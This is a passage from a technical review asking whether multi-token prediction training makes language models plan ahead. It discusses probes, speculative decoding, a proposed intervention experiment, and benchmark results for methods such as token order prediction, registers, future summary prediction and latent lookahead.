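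A comparison of objectives should therefore include a next-token model with extra losses at intermediate layers. If its hidden states contain as much information about later tokens as the multi-token model's, predicting several tokens does not explain the difference.

### What the measurements can confuse

Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples. A linear probe for Qwen3-1.7B with a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary would have 311 million weights, far more than 20,000 examples can determine. Training the same probe on both models helps, but one model's hidden states may still be easier to fit for reasons unrelated to later tokens.

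Pal and colleagues' linear method gives the probe less freedom. They trained a linear map to predict the final hidden state at a later position, then used the model's output matrix to turn the predicted state into a token. For Qwen3-1.7B, such a map would have about 4 million weights. Researchers could also train each probe on the token embeddings alone to measure how much it can predict before the model has done any processing.

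Weak probe results can be just as misleading. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained two-layer probes on their larger grammar model, and these clearly beat chance only for the next token, even though their codes had shown information about several later decisions in the same model. They attribute this to a weakness of probes, which seems likely because each probe had to process all the hidden states of a prompt at once. But it also means that the probes can't confirm the measurements made with codes.

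Predictable text causes a different error, because a probe can predict it accurately even when the hidden state contains no information about it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues illustrate this with an example, adapted here to whole numbers. Suppose a hidden state contains a random number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals the number half of the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe predicts the first target perfectly and often gets the second wrong, even though the hidden state contains 1.66 bits of information about the second and none about the first.

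Mutual information avoids this error because a constant shares no information with anything, but predictable text can still have some effect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues let each model generate its own continuation, and a model's later decisions are easier to predict when it writes more formulaic text. Giving both models the same continuation would remove that difference, although the comparison would then no longer measure the models' own choices.

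On the long paths, the multi-token model's hidden states may contain more information about later nodes because the model finds the right path more often, rather than the other way around. One could test this by comparing an earlier checkpoint of the multi-token model, which solved only 60% of the graphs, with the finished next-token model. If the checkpoint's hidden states were still more informative, higher accuracy would not explain the difference.

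### Why accepted drafts are a poor measure

Samragh and colleagues propose using speculative decoding to measure how much usable information a model has about future tokens. Its advantage is that it tests whole sequences of guesses, whereas a probe tests each distance separately. But it has a serious flaw for comparing training objectives, because the number of accepted drafts depends on the drafter as well as the trunk.

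Goel and colleagues got useful drafts from ordinary models without further training, so accepted drafts alone don't show that training has changed the hidden states. An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much it can matter how the drafter is built. SEED normally drafts with the model's own last two layers. When they gave the drafter a separate copy of these layers, with the same starting values, the share of accepted tokens fell from 73.0% to 68.5%. Accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell, from 57.5% to 44.1%, so the main model had changed too, and we can't attribute the lower acceptance to the drafter alone.

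Better drafting doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers either. When Lin and colleagues raised the weight of the drafting loss from 0.5 to 2.0, the average number of accepted tokens rose from 3.7 to 4.0, but accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.1%.

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* points out that drafts only have to match the model's own predictions. A model that writes simpler text can therefore accept more drafts without having more information about later tokens.

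To compare the trunks, researchers could freeze both models after training, discard any extra heads, and train identical new ones on each. They could then measure how well these heads predict the same held-out text. This would still be a kind of probe, but the drafter and the text would no longer differ between the models.

### The missing causal experiment

To find out whether multi-token training makes a model use later words to choose earlier ones, researchers would have to intervene in two models that differ only in their training objective. None of the studies discussed here reports such an experiment.

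Nainani and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B offers a partial template. They suppressed features found with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into components that are easier to interpret. A new pair of models would need a set of autoencoders trained for each, and if one set were better, its model might appear to plan more. Average-difference steering, which Maar and colleagues used for rhymes, needs no autoencoder and would be a useful second method.

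With the sentence about the accountant, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Train both models from scratch on the same text, with several random seeds, and keep only sentences in which both choose the right article about equally often.
2. At "is", shift the hidden state from "accountant" towards "pilot", which takes "a" instead of "an".
3. Adjust the size of the shift until it changes the relative probability of the two nouns equally in both models. To keep the article from influencing the nouns, measure them after "the".
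4. Remove "the", apply the same shift again and measure how the relative probability of "an" and "a" changes.
5. As a control, shift the state towards "auditor", which also takes "an", and in random directions. Neither should have much effect on the article.

The result for each model could be a single ratio:

$$R = \frac{\Delta \log\big(P(\text{an})/P(\text{a})\big)}{\Delta \log\big(P(\text{accountant})/P(\text{pilot})\big)}$$

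Here $\Delta$ is the change caused by the intervention. Suppose the shift cuts the odds of "accountant" versus "pilot" by a factor of ten in both models. If it cuts the odds of "an" versus "a" by a factor of two in the next-token model and five in the multi-token model, then $R$ is 0.30 for the next-token model and 0.70 for the multi-token model. The multi-token model's choice of article would depend more strongly on the coming noun.

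Combined with a probe, the experiment could distinguish four outcomes:

| Information about the noun at "is" | Effect on the article | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More after multi-token training | Larger | The extra loss led to more planning |
| More after multi-token training | The same | The extra information mainly serves the extra heads |
| The same | Larger | The model makes more use of information that both models have |
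| The same | The same | The extra loss did not affect planning here |

Parallel heads would allow a more specific test. Researchers could find the change in the trunk's output at "is" that most reduces the second head's score for "accountant" and check whether the same change affects the first head's choice of article. If it doesn't, the two heads probably rely on different information at that point. The trunk could still have used the noun to choose the article in an earlier layer, so researchers would have to repeat the intervention there.

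The choice of a single article, such as "a" or "an", shows planning only two tokens ahead. Measuring a planning horizon would require longer dependencies, such as rhymes, and interventions at increasing distances from the final word. The ratio would then show how far in advance the final word influences the words before it.

A matched pair of models with 1.5 billion parameters might be too small to pass the test under either objective, since even the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often chose the wrong article. Star graphs would take less compute, because models with fewer than 30 million parameters can solve them. Researchers could replace a later node on the correct path with one from another path and see whether the first step changes to match. As with the attention maps, they would need a next-token model that also solves the task.

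## Do the gains on code and text come from planning?

Benchmark scores don't show that planning causes the gains from multi-token training. The gains are clearest when larger models write code. Results on other tasks are mixed, several gains shrink as the training data grows, and small models also improve on a task that requires no lookahead. This suggests that the extra loss helps models learn general skills faster, which may or may not include planning.

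### Code scores by model size

In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. The table gives pass@1, the average percentage of exercises a model solves with one attempt at each.

| Parameters | Training tokens | MBPP, next-token | MBPP, four-token | HumanEval, next-token | HumanEval, four-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
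| 0.3 billion | 91 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 91 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 91 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 210 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 210 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Four-token training made the two smallest models worse and the two largest better. The largest model's reported 12% gain on HumanEval is a rise of 1.7 percentage points, or about three of the 164 exercises. Its gain on MBPP is larger, at 4.5 points.

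The rows differ in more than model size. The two largest models were also trained on more than twice as much code. To make room for the extra heads, the smallest model loses 3 of its 18 layers for predicting the next token, while the largest loses only 3 of 40. This could explain part of the damage to small models.

### The best number of tokens

Gloeckle and colleagues also varied the number of predicted tokens in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code. They used the introductory problems from APPS, a harder collection of programming problems.

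| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens was best on MBPP and HumanEval but worst on APPS. If predicting further ahead taught a model to plan further ahead, longer windows might keep helping. The eight-token model scored lower than the four-token model on MBPP and HumanEval, but this could also be because it predicts the next token with 25 layers instead of 32.

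The MBPP gain seems fairly robust. The paper reports five versions of the four-token model, with different heads or numbers of layers. All of them beat the next-token model on MBPP, but only one did on HumanEval.

The scores also depend heavily on the evaluation, so only comparisons within a table are meaningful. A next-token model of this size scores 23.9% on MBPP in the first table and 30.0% in the second, although the paper lists the same training settings for both. For the second table, Gloeckle and colleagues used the sampling temperature that gave each model its best test score, which may explain some of the difference.

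With 1 trillion training tokens, the four-token model's advantage on MBPP fell from 3.8 to 2.4 points (43.1% compared with 40.7% for the next-token model). Its advantage on HumanEval disappeared (31.6% compared with 31.7%), and it again did worse on APPS.

The largest gain came from models that read single bytes. Predicting eight bytes at once raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%, but with 32 bytes it fell to 23.0%. A token in this training data averages about 2.7 bytes, so eight bytes are about three tokens. A model that predicts one byte often only has to finish a word, and the extra heads make it predict the next word or two as well. The gain is large because the original target was so short, so it isn't evidence of planning over long distances.

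### Ordinary text and mathematics

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of ordinary text. On six standard benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, two-token training made no difference and four-token training made the model slightly worse. They argue that such benchmarks are poor tests of generation because the model only has to assign probabilities to supplied answers.

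They therefore fine-tuned the models on eight summarisation datasets and measured how much the summaries overlapped with human ones. The next-token model averaged 26.2 out of 100, and both multi-token models scored about half a point higher. After 500 billion training tokens, the advantage was about 0.3 points.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was clearly ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but behind it after 500 billion. The four-token model was behind both times. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps a model learn step-by-step solutions from limited data but hurts performance once the model has learned them.

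### DeepSeek's tests of its module

DeepSeek trained models of two sizes with and without one extra module. The smaller has 15.7 billion parameters and saw 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger has 228.7 billion and saw 540 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives these results, in per cent except for the first row:

| Benchmark | Smaller, without | Smaller, with | Larger, without | Larger, with |
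|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, loss in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 56.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| NaturalQuestions, factual questions | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 39.2 | 41.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning tasks | 39.0 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
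| HumanEval | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 | 36.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

Most scores rose, except on NaturalQuestions for the smaller model and MMLU for the larger one. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed. Scores improved little on factual questions and more on mathematics and HumanEval, as one would expect if the module helped with planning.

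However, the two code benchmarks don't fit this explanation well. The larger model gained 9.2 points on HumanEval and only 0.6 on MBPP, whereas Meta's models gained mainly on MBPP. Both benchmarks consist of short Python exercises, so a general improvement in planning should raise scores on both. DeepSeek doesn't report repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Changes that have nothing to do with later tokens can produce similar gains. DeepSeek-V3 divides its work among many subnetworks, called experts. In the same report, a new way of balancing the load between experts raised the larger model's score from 40.2% to 46.3% on HumanEval and from 70.7% to 74.5% on GSM8K. Higher scores on code and mathematics therefore don't by themselves show that a model is planning.

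Gloeckle and colleagues' choice-point argument can't explain DeepSeek's gains either, because the module receives the true next token.

### Later tests on small models

*KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean-English model, tested DeepSeek's multi-token prediction design on a model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens. Next-token training did better on average, although the results varied by task. DeepSeek's smaller model was trained on 22 times as much text.

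In *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025) trained models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on 1.7 billion tokens. With the smaller model, next-token training reached a loss of 1.08 bits per byte on held-out text. Adding one extra linear head raised the loss to 1.12, and adding three raised it to 1.19. These heads didn't replace any layers, so having fewer layers can't be the only reason small models do badly with multi-token prediction.

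They then varied the number of predicted tokens over the course of training. A forward curriculum starts with one token and adds more, while a reverse curriculum starts with several and ends with one. The reverse curriculum lowered the four-token model's loss from 1.19 to about 1.12, which was still higher than with next-token training.

Byte-level models did benefit. Next-byte training reached 1.14 bits per byte, and a reverse curriculum that began by predicting four bytes reached about 1.12. Four bytes are little more than one token in this data, so this gain too comes from extending the target very slightly.

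In an even smaller test, Aynetdinov and Akbik, in *Babies Learn to Look Ahead*, trained a model with 130 million parameters for ten passes over 10 million words. They compared next-token training with two-token training throughout, in the first half only (reverse) and in the second half only (forward):

| Training | Entity tracking | Grammar (BLiMP) | Language understanding after fine-tuning (SuperGLUE) |
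|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13.7 | 62.2 | 63.6 |
| Two-token throughout | 17.9 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| Two-token first, then next-token | 18.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Next-token first, then two-token | 13.4 | 61.5 | 63.5 |

Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow how the things described in a text change. Aynetdinov and Akbik attribute the improvement on this task to the model looking ahead more. But the task mainly requires a model to use what it has already read, so better memory for earlier text would be a simpler explanation.

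They also found that the two-token models' predictions matched human reading times slightly better. This result reversed when they halved the vocabulary, but the improvement in entity tracking remained.

The paper describes multi-token prediction as a risk for models below 7 billion parameters, but Gloeckle and colleagues had already found gains on MBPP at 1.3 billion. The model size at which it starts to help seems to depend on the task, the data and the design of the heads.

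Model size also mattered on artificial sentences. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) describes GPT-2 models trained to predict three tokens at a time on text from a synthetic grammar. When generating text, they kept only the first token of each group. Training this way helped the larger models produce valid sentences but made the smaller ones worse at it.

A possible reason is that larger models need to learn less to make the extra predictions. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) tested models trained only on next-token prediction and found that larger ones were better at predicting a token beyond the next one. The paper suggests that larger models concentrate their probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves fewer continuations to consider.

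### What each explanation predicts

Planning is one of at least four explanations for the gains. They can overlap, but they predict different patterns of scores:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| More training signal per token | Gains on most tasks and a lower next-token loss, especially when data is scarce |
| Regularisation, which reduces overfitting to the training text | Gains mainly when a model sees the same text many times |
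| Earlier formation of general circuits | Gains that fade once next-token training has taught the same skill, including on tasks that need no lookahead |
| Planning | Gains where an early token depends on a later one, and little change elsewhere |

The first reason DeepSeek gave for its module was that it makes the training signal denser. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) similarly describes such losses as an attempt to get more information from each training step. The shrinking gains on MBPP and summarisation fit this explanation, but the next-token loss does not, since it barely changed in DeepSeek's models and rose in the small models with extra heads.

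*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* gives a more direct reason to doubt that extra labels are what helps. Let $p$ be an extra head's probabilities for a later token, $q$ the main model's probabilities for the same token once it has read everything before it, and $x$ a vector with a 1 for the token that actually occurs. With $W$ as the output matrix, the gradient that reaches the extra head's hidden state is

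$$W^\top(p - x) = W^\top(p - q) + W^\top(q - x)$$

Suppose the extra head at "is" gives "accountant" a probability of 0.1, and the main model gives it 0.4 after reading "an". For this word, $p - x$ is −0.9. Of this, −0.3 is the difference between the two predictions, and −0.6 is the main model's error. The second part is noisy because the text could easily have continued with another noun, such as "auditor".

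The paper's method, Soft-MTP, keeps the part of the training signal that depends on the actual later token from reaching the heads and the trunk, so they learn only to anticipate what the main model will predict later. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, Soft-MTP gave better next-token predictions and higher accuracy on downstream tasks than standard multi-token training. This suggests that the part it removes does more harm than good at these sizes.

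This result favours lookahead representations over extra labels as the explanation. But the comparison is between two kinds of multi-token training, so it doesn't show that the remaining signal improves on next-token training alone.

### Overfitting and early skills

Regularisation is consistent with the results of the experiment on 10 million words. Entity-tracking scores dropped sharply after the first pass over the data, but models that began with two-token training kept more of the skill for longer. Adding the extra loss in the second half of training didn't help, which is why Aynetdinov and Akbik describe the loss as a regulariser in the early phase.

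Overfitting to repeated text can't explain the gains on code, though. Gloeckle and colleagues found the 3.8-point gain on MBPP in a model that had completed only 80% of one pass through its data. The gain was smaller in the run with 1 trillion tokens, where the model saw its data four times. That run was also longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, but if the gain came from regularisation, it should have grown with more repetition.

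The experiment with invented names in children's stories is the best evidence that the extra loss helps general circuits form earlier. It tests induction, which means continuing a pattern the way it continued earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B".

This task requires no lookahead, because the first half of the name is already in the input and the model only has to find where it appeared earlier. Yet two-token training clearly helped the smallest models. The advantage shrank with larger models and richer training data, and above 100 million parameters the extra loss made scores slightly worse.

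Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that the extra loss teaches a model to move information between positions and stops helping with this task once the model can do so. This could also explain the reversal on GSM8K and the success of the reverse curriculum on entity tracking, where the extra loss was most useful early in training.

The explanation fits the results on model size less well. Predicting extra tokens helped the smallest models with induction but made small models worse at code. Gloeckle and colleagues reply that larger models learn more advanced skills, which the extra loss also supports. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because one can always say that a model that shows no gain has already learned the skill or is too small to learn it. Testing one skill repeatedly during training would help. If the explanation is right, the multi-token model should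 learn the skill first and the next-token model should catch up later.

### Arithmetic and extra time to compute

Code contains early tokens that depend on later ones. For example, a program should begin with `import math` only if a later line uses that library. But benchmarks measure whether the whole program passes its tests, so a higher score doesn't show whether the model improved at such choices or at something else.

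Gloeckle and colleagues used a more controlled task, arithmetic with polynomials. All coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 6, with 7 wrapping around to 0, and powers of $X$ above the fourth are dropped. For example,

$$(3 + 5X)(4 + 2X) = 12 + 26X + 10X^2 = 5 + 5X + 3X^2$$

The model reads a polynomial expression and must write the coefficients of the result. The training expressions contained one to five operations, such as addition, multiplication or substituting one polynomial into another. Multi-token training improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. It also helped on expressions longer than those in training, though accuracy there remained low. Switching to the multi-token loss helped more than increasing the model from 30 to 100 million parameters.

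The task requires several steps of hidden computation but not planning in the full sense, because each coefficient follows from the expression and the model can compute it without first computing later ones. The gain shows that multi-token training can improve multi-step computation even when no choice depends on a later token.

Gloeckle and colleagues then tested whether multi-token models are better at sharing computation between positions, which would include pre-caching. They inserted five or ten meaningless pause tokens between the expression and the answer. A model can use these positions to start computing the answer before writing it. If multi-token training mainly taught models to prepare in this way, its advantage should have grown with the extra positions.

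The multi-token models still did better, but by about the same margin as without pause tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues also added spaces and line breaks to programming prompts. Averaged over the benchmarks, this raised the four-token model's score by 0.14 points and lowered the next-token model's by 0.01, an effect they call marginal.

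## Does predicting a more distant or more compressed future help more?

Predicting further ahead doesn't reliably make a model better. In the most direct comparison, an extra head that predicted a random later token hurt an 8-billion-parameter model, and usually hurt it more when the token could be further away. Predicting a summary of the later text worked better, but the benefit depended on the summary and the task. The largest gains come from a method that also uses more computation before the model writes, so it's hard to tell how much the prediction itself contributes.

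A window of four tokens can't reach a rhyme eight tokens away, and adding a head for every further token soon becomes too expensive. Joint prediction, which Ahn and colleagues proposed, changes what the extra module can read. The methods in this table mainly change what the model has to predict:

| Method | Target of the extra loss | Extra computation when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Token order prediction | The upcoming tokens, ranked by nearness | None |
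| Register tokens | One exact token at a varying distance | None |
| Future summary prediction | A compressed version of the later text | None |
| Latent lookahead | Each of the next tokens, after repeated passes through the model | About 70 passes in the largest test |

### Ranking upcoming tokens

Zuhri and colleagues suspect that predicting later tokens exactly is too hard to be a useful extra task. Their method, token order prediction, adds a single matrix $U$ that turns the last hidden state $h_t$ into one score per vocabulary token. If token $v$ next occurs $d$ places ahead, its target score $y_{t,v}$ is $W - d$, where $W$ is the size of the window. Tokens that don't occur in the window get a target of minus infinity. The loss compares the two sets of scores:

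$$L_{\mathrm{TOP}} = -\sum_t \sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(y_t)_v \,\log \mathrm{softmax}(U h_t)_v$$

Zuhri and colleagues add this to the ordinary next-token loss and discard the matrix after training.

In the accountant sentence, the target at "is" gives 67% of the weight to "an", 24% to "accountant" and 9% to the full stop. In a longer text without repeated words, the next four tokens get 63%, 23%, 9% and 3%, and all later tokens together get less than 2%, however large the window is. Meta's four parallel heads give each of the four tokens 25%. Token order prediction therefore requires less exact predictions, but it puts more of its weight on the nearest tokens than Meta's design does, even though Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full length of the training text.

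This probably explains why the window size made no consistent difference. In models with 340 million parameters, the best window was 16 tokens for one benchmark, 128 for another and 4 for a third. Zuhri and colleagues suggest that different tasks benefit from different amounts of lookahead. But the targets for these windows are almost identical, so the differences are more likely to be noise.

They also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens, using four-token prediction for the two standard designs. They then trained copies further on mathematics or code. Code scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts:

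| Benchmark | Next-token | Meta's design | DeepSeek's design | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 67.4 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.3 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 50.8 | 7.5 | 55.6 |
| MATH | 21.7 | 19.3 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval | 36.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| MBPP | 44.6 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 48.5 |

Token order prediction beat next-token training on seven of nine general benchmarks, but the results on mathematics and code were mixed. The largest gain was on factual questions, which need little planning. DeepSeek's design did so badly on mathematics that Zuhri and colleagues suspect overfitting, which makes that comparison weak evidence about the objective. The standard designs also had three fewer trunk layers to make room for their heads, while token order prediction kept the whole trunk.

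When Zuhri and colleagues used the ranking for speculative decoding, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted at most 1.55 tokens per pass, compared with 2.49 for parallel heads. The model with the better benchmark scores was worse at predicting later tokens exactly. This supports their view that exact prediction isn't necessary for a gain, although the ranking model may also have accepted fewer tokens because a single matrix can compute less than a transformer layer.

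The ranking target may help on star graphs for a different reason. For the path 5, 12, 3, 9, 16, the target at node 5 gives 64% of the weight to node 12, 24% to node 3, 9% to node 9 and 3% to node 16, so it rewards searches of one, two and three lookups at the same position. A single matrix can't do any of these lookups, so the trunk has to do them.

### Varying the distance

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, kept exact targets but varied how far ahead they lie. During training, they insert an extra input vector, called a register, after each token. For each training text they draw a distance $d$ at random, up to a chosen maximum, and every register in that text predicts the token $d$ places ahead:

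$$L = (1-a)\,L_1 - a \sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+d} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t, r_d)$$

Here $r_d$ is the register and $a$ sets the weight of the extra loss. All registers share one learned vector. The model can distinguish the distances because each register has the position number of the ordinary token that would normally make the same prediction.

Registers can attend to the ordinary tokens before them, but no other token can attend to a register, so developers can leave the registers out after training. A register passes through every layer, so it can do much of the prediction itself, like the placeholders in Apple's method for faster generation. The extra loss trains an ordinary hidden state only to carry information that a register reads from it. This is less direct than using a parallel head that reads the trunk's output.

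Gerontopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, on the GSM8K training problems and on a larger set of similar problems. Next-token training scored 38.9% with the small set and 66.1% with the large one. The table shows how the scores changed with the maximum distance:

| Furthest token predicted | Parallel heads, small set | Registers, small set | Parallel heads, large set | Registers, large set |
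|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 41.6 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| 6 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 | 68.2 |

Registers did better than parallel heads in seven of the eight comparisons, but predicting more than four tokens ahead brought no further gain. The method uses the same amount of compute at any distance, so compute doesn't limit the useful range here.

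Registers also make the training text longer, which adds computation. To check whether this explains the gain, Gerontopoulos and colleagues trained the other models for about twice as long, which didn't improve them. With Llama 3 8B, registers raised the score from 66.4% to 67.9% with the small set but only from 87.3% to 87.6% with their largest one.

An experiment on images suggests measuring a target's distance within the image rather than in tokens. The model writes an image as 256 tokens, row by row, so the token directly below another comes 16 places later. Gerontopoulos and colleagues compared registers that predict up to four tokens along the row with registers that predict tokens in a surrounding square, up to 51 places ahead. They scored the generated images by their statistical difference from real ones, so lower is better. Next-token training scored 6.18, registers along the row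 5.79 and registers in the square 5.09. A square of four by four tokens worked better than three by three or five by five. The distant targets apparently helped because they were close to the current token in the image.

### Summarising the later text

In writing, nobody can say in advance which later token is related to the present one. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, therefore train a single extra head $A$ to predict a summary $s_t$ of the later text:

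$$L = L_1 + \sum_t \ell\big(A(x_1, \dots, x_t),\, s_t\big)$$

Their simpler summary is a bag of words, which records which tokens occur in a window but not where. At "records", the bag for the rest of the accountant sentence contains "an", "accountant" and the full stop. It leaves out "is", because the ordinary head already predicts that. The extra head gives each vocabulary token $i$ a score $z_i$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a separate probability of occurring. With $s_i = 1$ for tokens in the bag and $s_i = 0$ for all others, the loss is

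$$\ell = -\sum_i w_i \big[s_i \log \sigma(z_i) + (1 - s_i)\log(1 - \sigma(z_i))\big]$$

The weights $w_i$ can make informative words count for more than common ones.

Mahajan and colleagues found that models trained to predict a bag of future tokens solved star graphs that models with extra heads couldn't. On graphs with two paths of eight nodes, accuracy was 45% with next-token training, 48% with four extra heads and 100% with the bag. On paths of six nodes, accuracy rose from 66% with one extra head to 97% with four, and was again 100% with the bag. Predicting more distant tokens clearly helps on this task, where every node in the window belongs to the answer.

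A second artificial task tests the bag when most of the window is irrelevant. Each sequence consists of several unrelated groups, and in each group three "child" tokens come before the "parent" that determines which children are allowed. Predicting the parent early helps a model learn which children belong together. The bag sped up learning when there were few groups, but not when there were more than six, because it also included tokens from the other groups.

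Mahajan and colleagues' main method learns the summary instead. A second language model of the same size reads the text backwards and learns to predict each token from those that follow it. For position $t$, the summary is this model's hidden state after it has read back as far as $x_{t+2}$, and the loss is the squared distance between that state and the extra head's output. At "is", the backward model has read the full stop and "accountant" and is about to predict "an". Its hidden state should therefore contain what matters about "accountant" for choosing the article, and little else. In the task with the groups, this summary sped up learning regardless of the number of groups.

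### Distance and exactness at 8 billion parameters

Mahajan and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. All versions in the table have the same architecture and at most one extra head. ARC-Easy is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The other scores are percentages of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Target of the extra head | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | HumanEval+ | ARC-Easy |
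|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (next-token training) | 71.6 | 34.2 | 65.7 | 47.8 | 71.8 |
| The token after next | 67.8 | 30.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| A random token, window of 4 | 63.9 | 27.7 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 72.2 |
| A random token, window of 12 | 62.1 | 28.7 | 62.3 | 48.6 | 71.0 |
| A random token, window of 32 | 59.8 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 56.4 |
| Bag of words, window of 12 | 69.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 | 50.8 | 73.7 |
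| Bag of words, window of 100 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 66.2 |
| Summary from the backward model | 70.5 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 | 76.6 |

Random targets did worse as the window grew, which seems to contradict the success of registers. The results probably differ because a register's position number specifies the distance, whereas this head receives only the text so far, which doesn't specify which later token to predict. The register results also come from fine-tuning and from shorter distances.

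With a window of 12, predicting the bag did better than predicting a random token on all five benchmarks. So when the target is distant, it helps not to require one exact token. A longer bag wasn't consistently better, since going from 12 to 100 tokens raised the GSM8K score by 1.5 points but lowered the ARC-Easy score by 7.5 points. On mathematics, the bags did no better than next-token training. They mostly made up for the losses that predicting the token after next had caused there.

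The backward model's summary gave the best overall results, beating next-token training on every benchmark except GSM8K. But training the backward model roughly doubles the computation required, and Mahajan and colleagues don't account for this in their comparison. They argue that data is now scarcer than computation for developers, which makes the method attractive but doesn't explain why it works.

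Matching the backward model's summary may help for a reason that has little to do with planning. The backward model predicts the next token from this summary, so matching it resembles learning from a teacher model that has access to the later text. A model could match much of the summary just by predicting the next token better. One could test this by using a teacher that reads forwards and uses the same amount of compute.

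When Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's design did best on four of six benchmarks. Two of these were versions of ARC, where all scores were between 24% and 30%. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so these two results can't show which objective is better.

Predicting a bag of tokens can also help by saving computation. For the first part of training, *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* averages the vectors of several consecutive tokens into one input and has the model predict the next group as a bag. With the same computing time, a 3-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.68, compared with 2.81 for ordinary training. An ordinary model that read the same amount of text did slightly better, at 2.64, but took two and a half times as long. The benefit therefore comes from reading more text rather than from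 a more informative target. The loss function also matters, since a version with binary cross-entropy, the kind of loss Mahajan and colleagues use, did worse than ordinary training, though the bag was that model's only target.

### Computing ahead before each choice

The methods so far leave the finished model's computation unchanged. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, an Apple paper presented at an ICLR workshop, train a model to compute ahead while it writes. At a chosen position, the model does the following:

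1. It takes its final hidden state and adds it to the input as if it were the next token's vector.
2. It runs again and adds the new hidden state in the same way, until there are $\tau$ such latent vectors.
3. It runs once more, with the latent vectors now attending to one another in both directions.
4. It chooses the next token from the output at the first latent vector.

During training, the output at the $j$-th latent vector has to predict the token $j$ places ahead. With $z_1, \dots, z_\tau$ as the latent vectors at position $i$, the extra loss there is

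$$L_{\mathrm{latent}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log P_\theta(x_{i+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i, z_1, \dots, z_\tau)$$

Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3. A model that solves the later cell before filling the first one can rule out 3 and put 1 there. Because the latent vectors attend in both directions, the prediction for the later cell can influence the choice for the first one.

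Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers from scratch. They compared latent lookahead with next-token training and with the same number of pause tokens. ProsQA asks which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a given start. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
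| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The gains on Sudoku and ProsQA are large. On the maze test, latent lookahead and next-token training differ by only six mazes out of 200, which could easily be chance.

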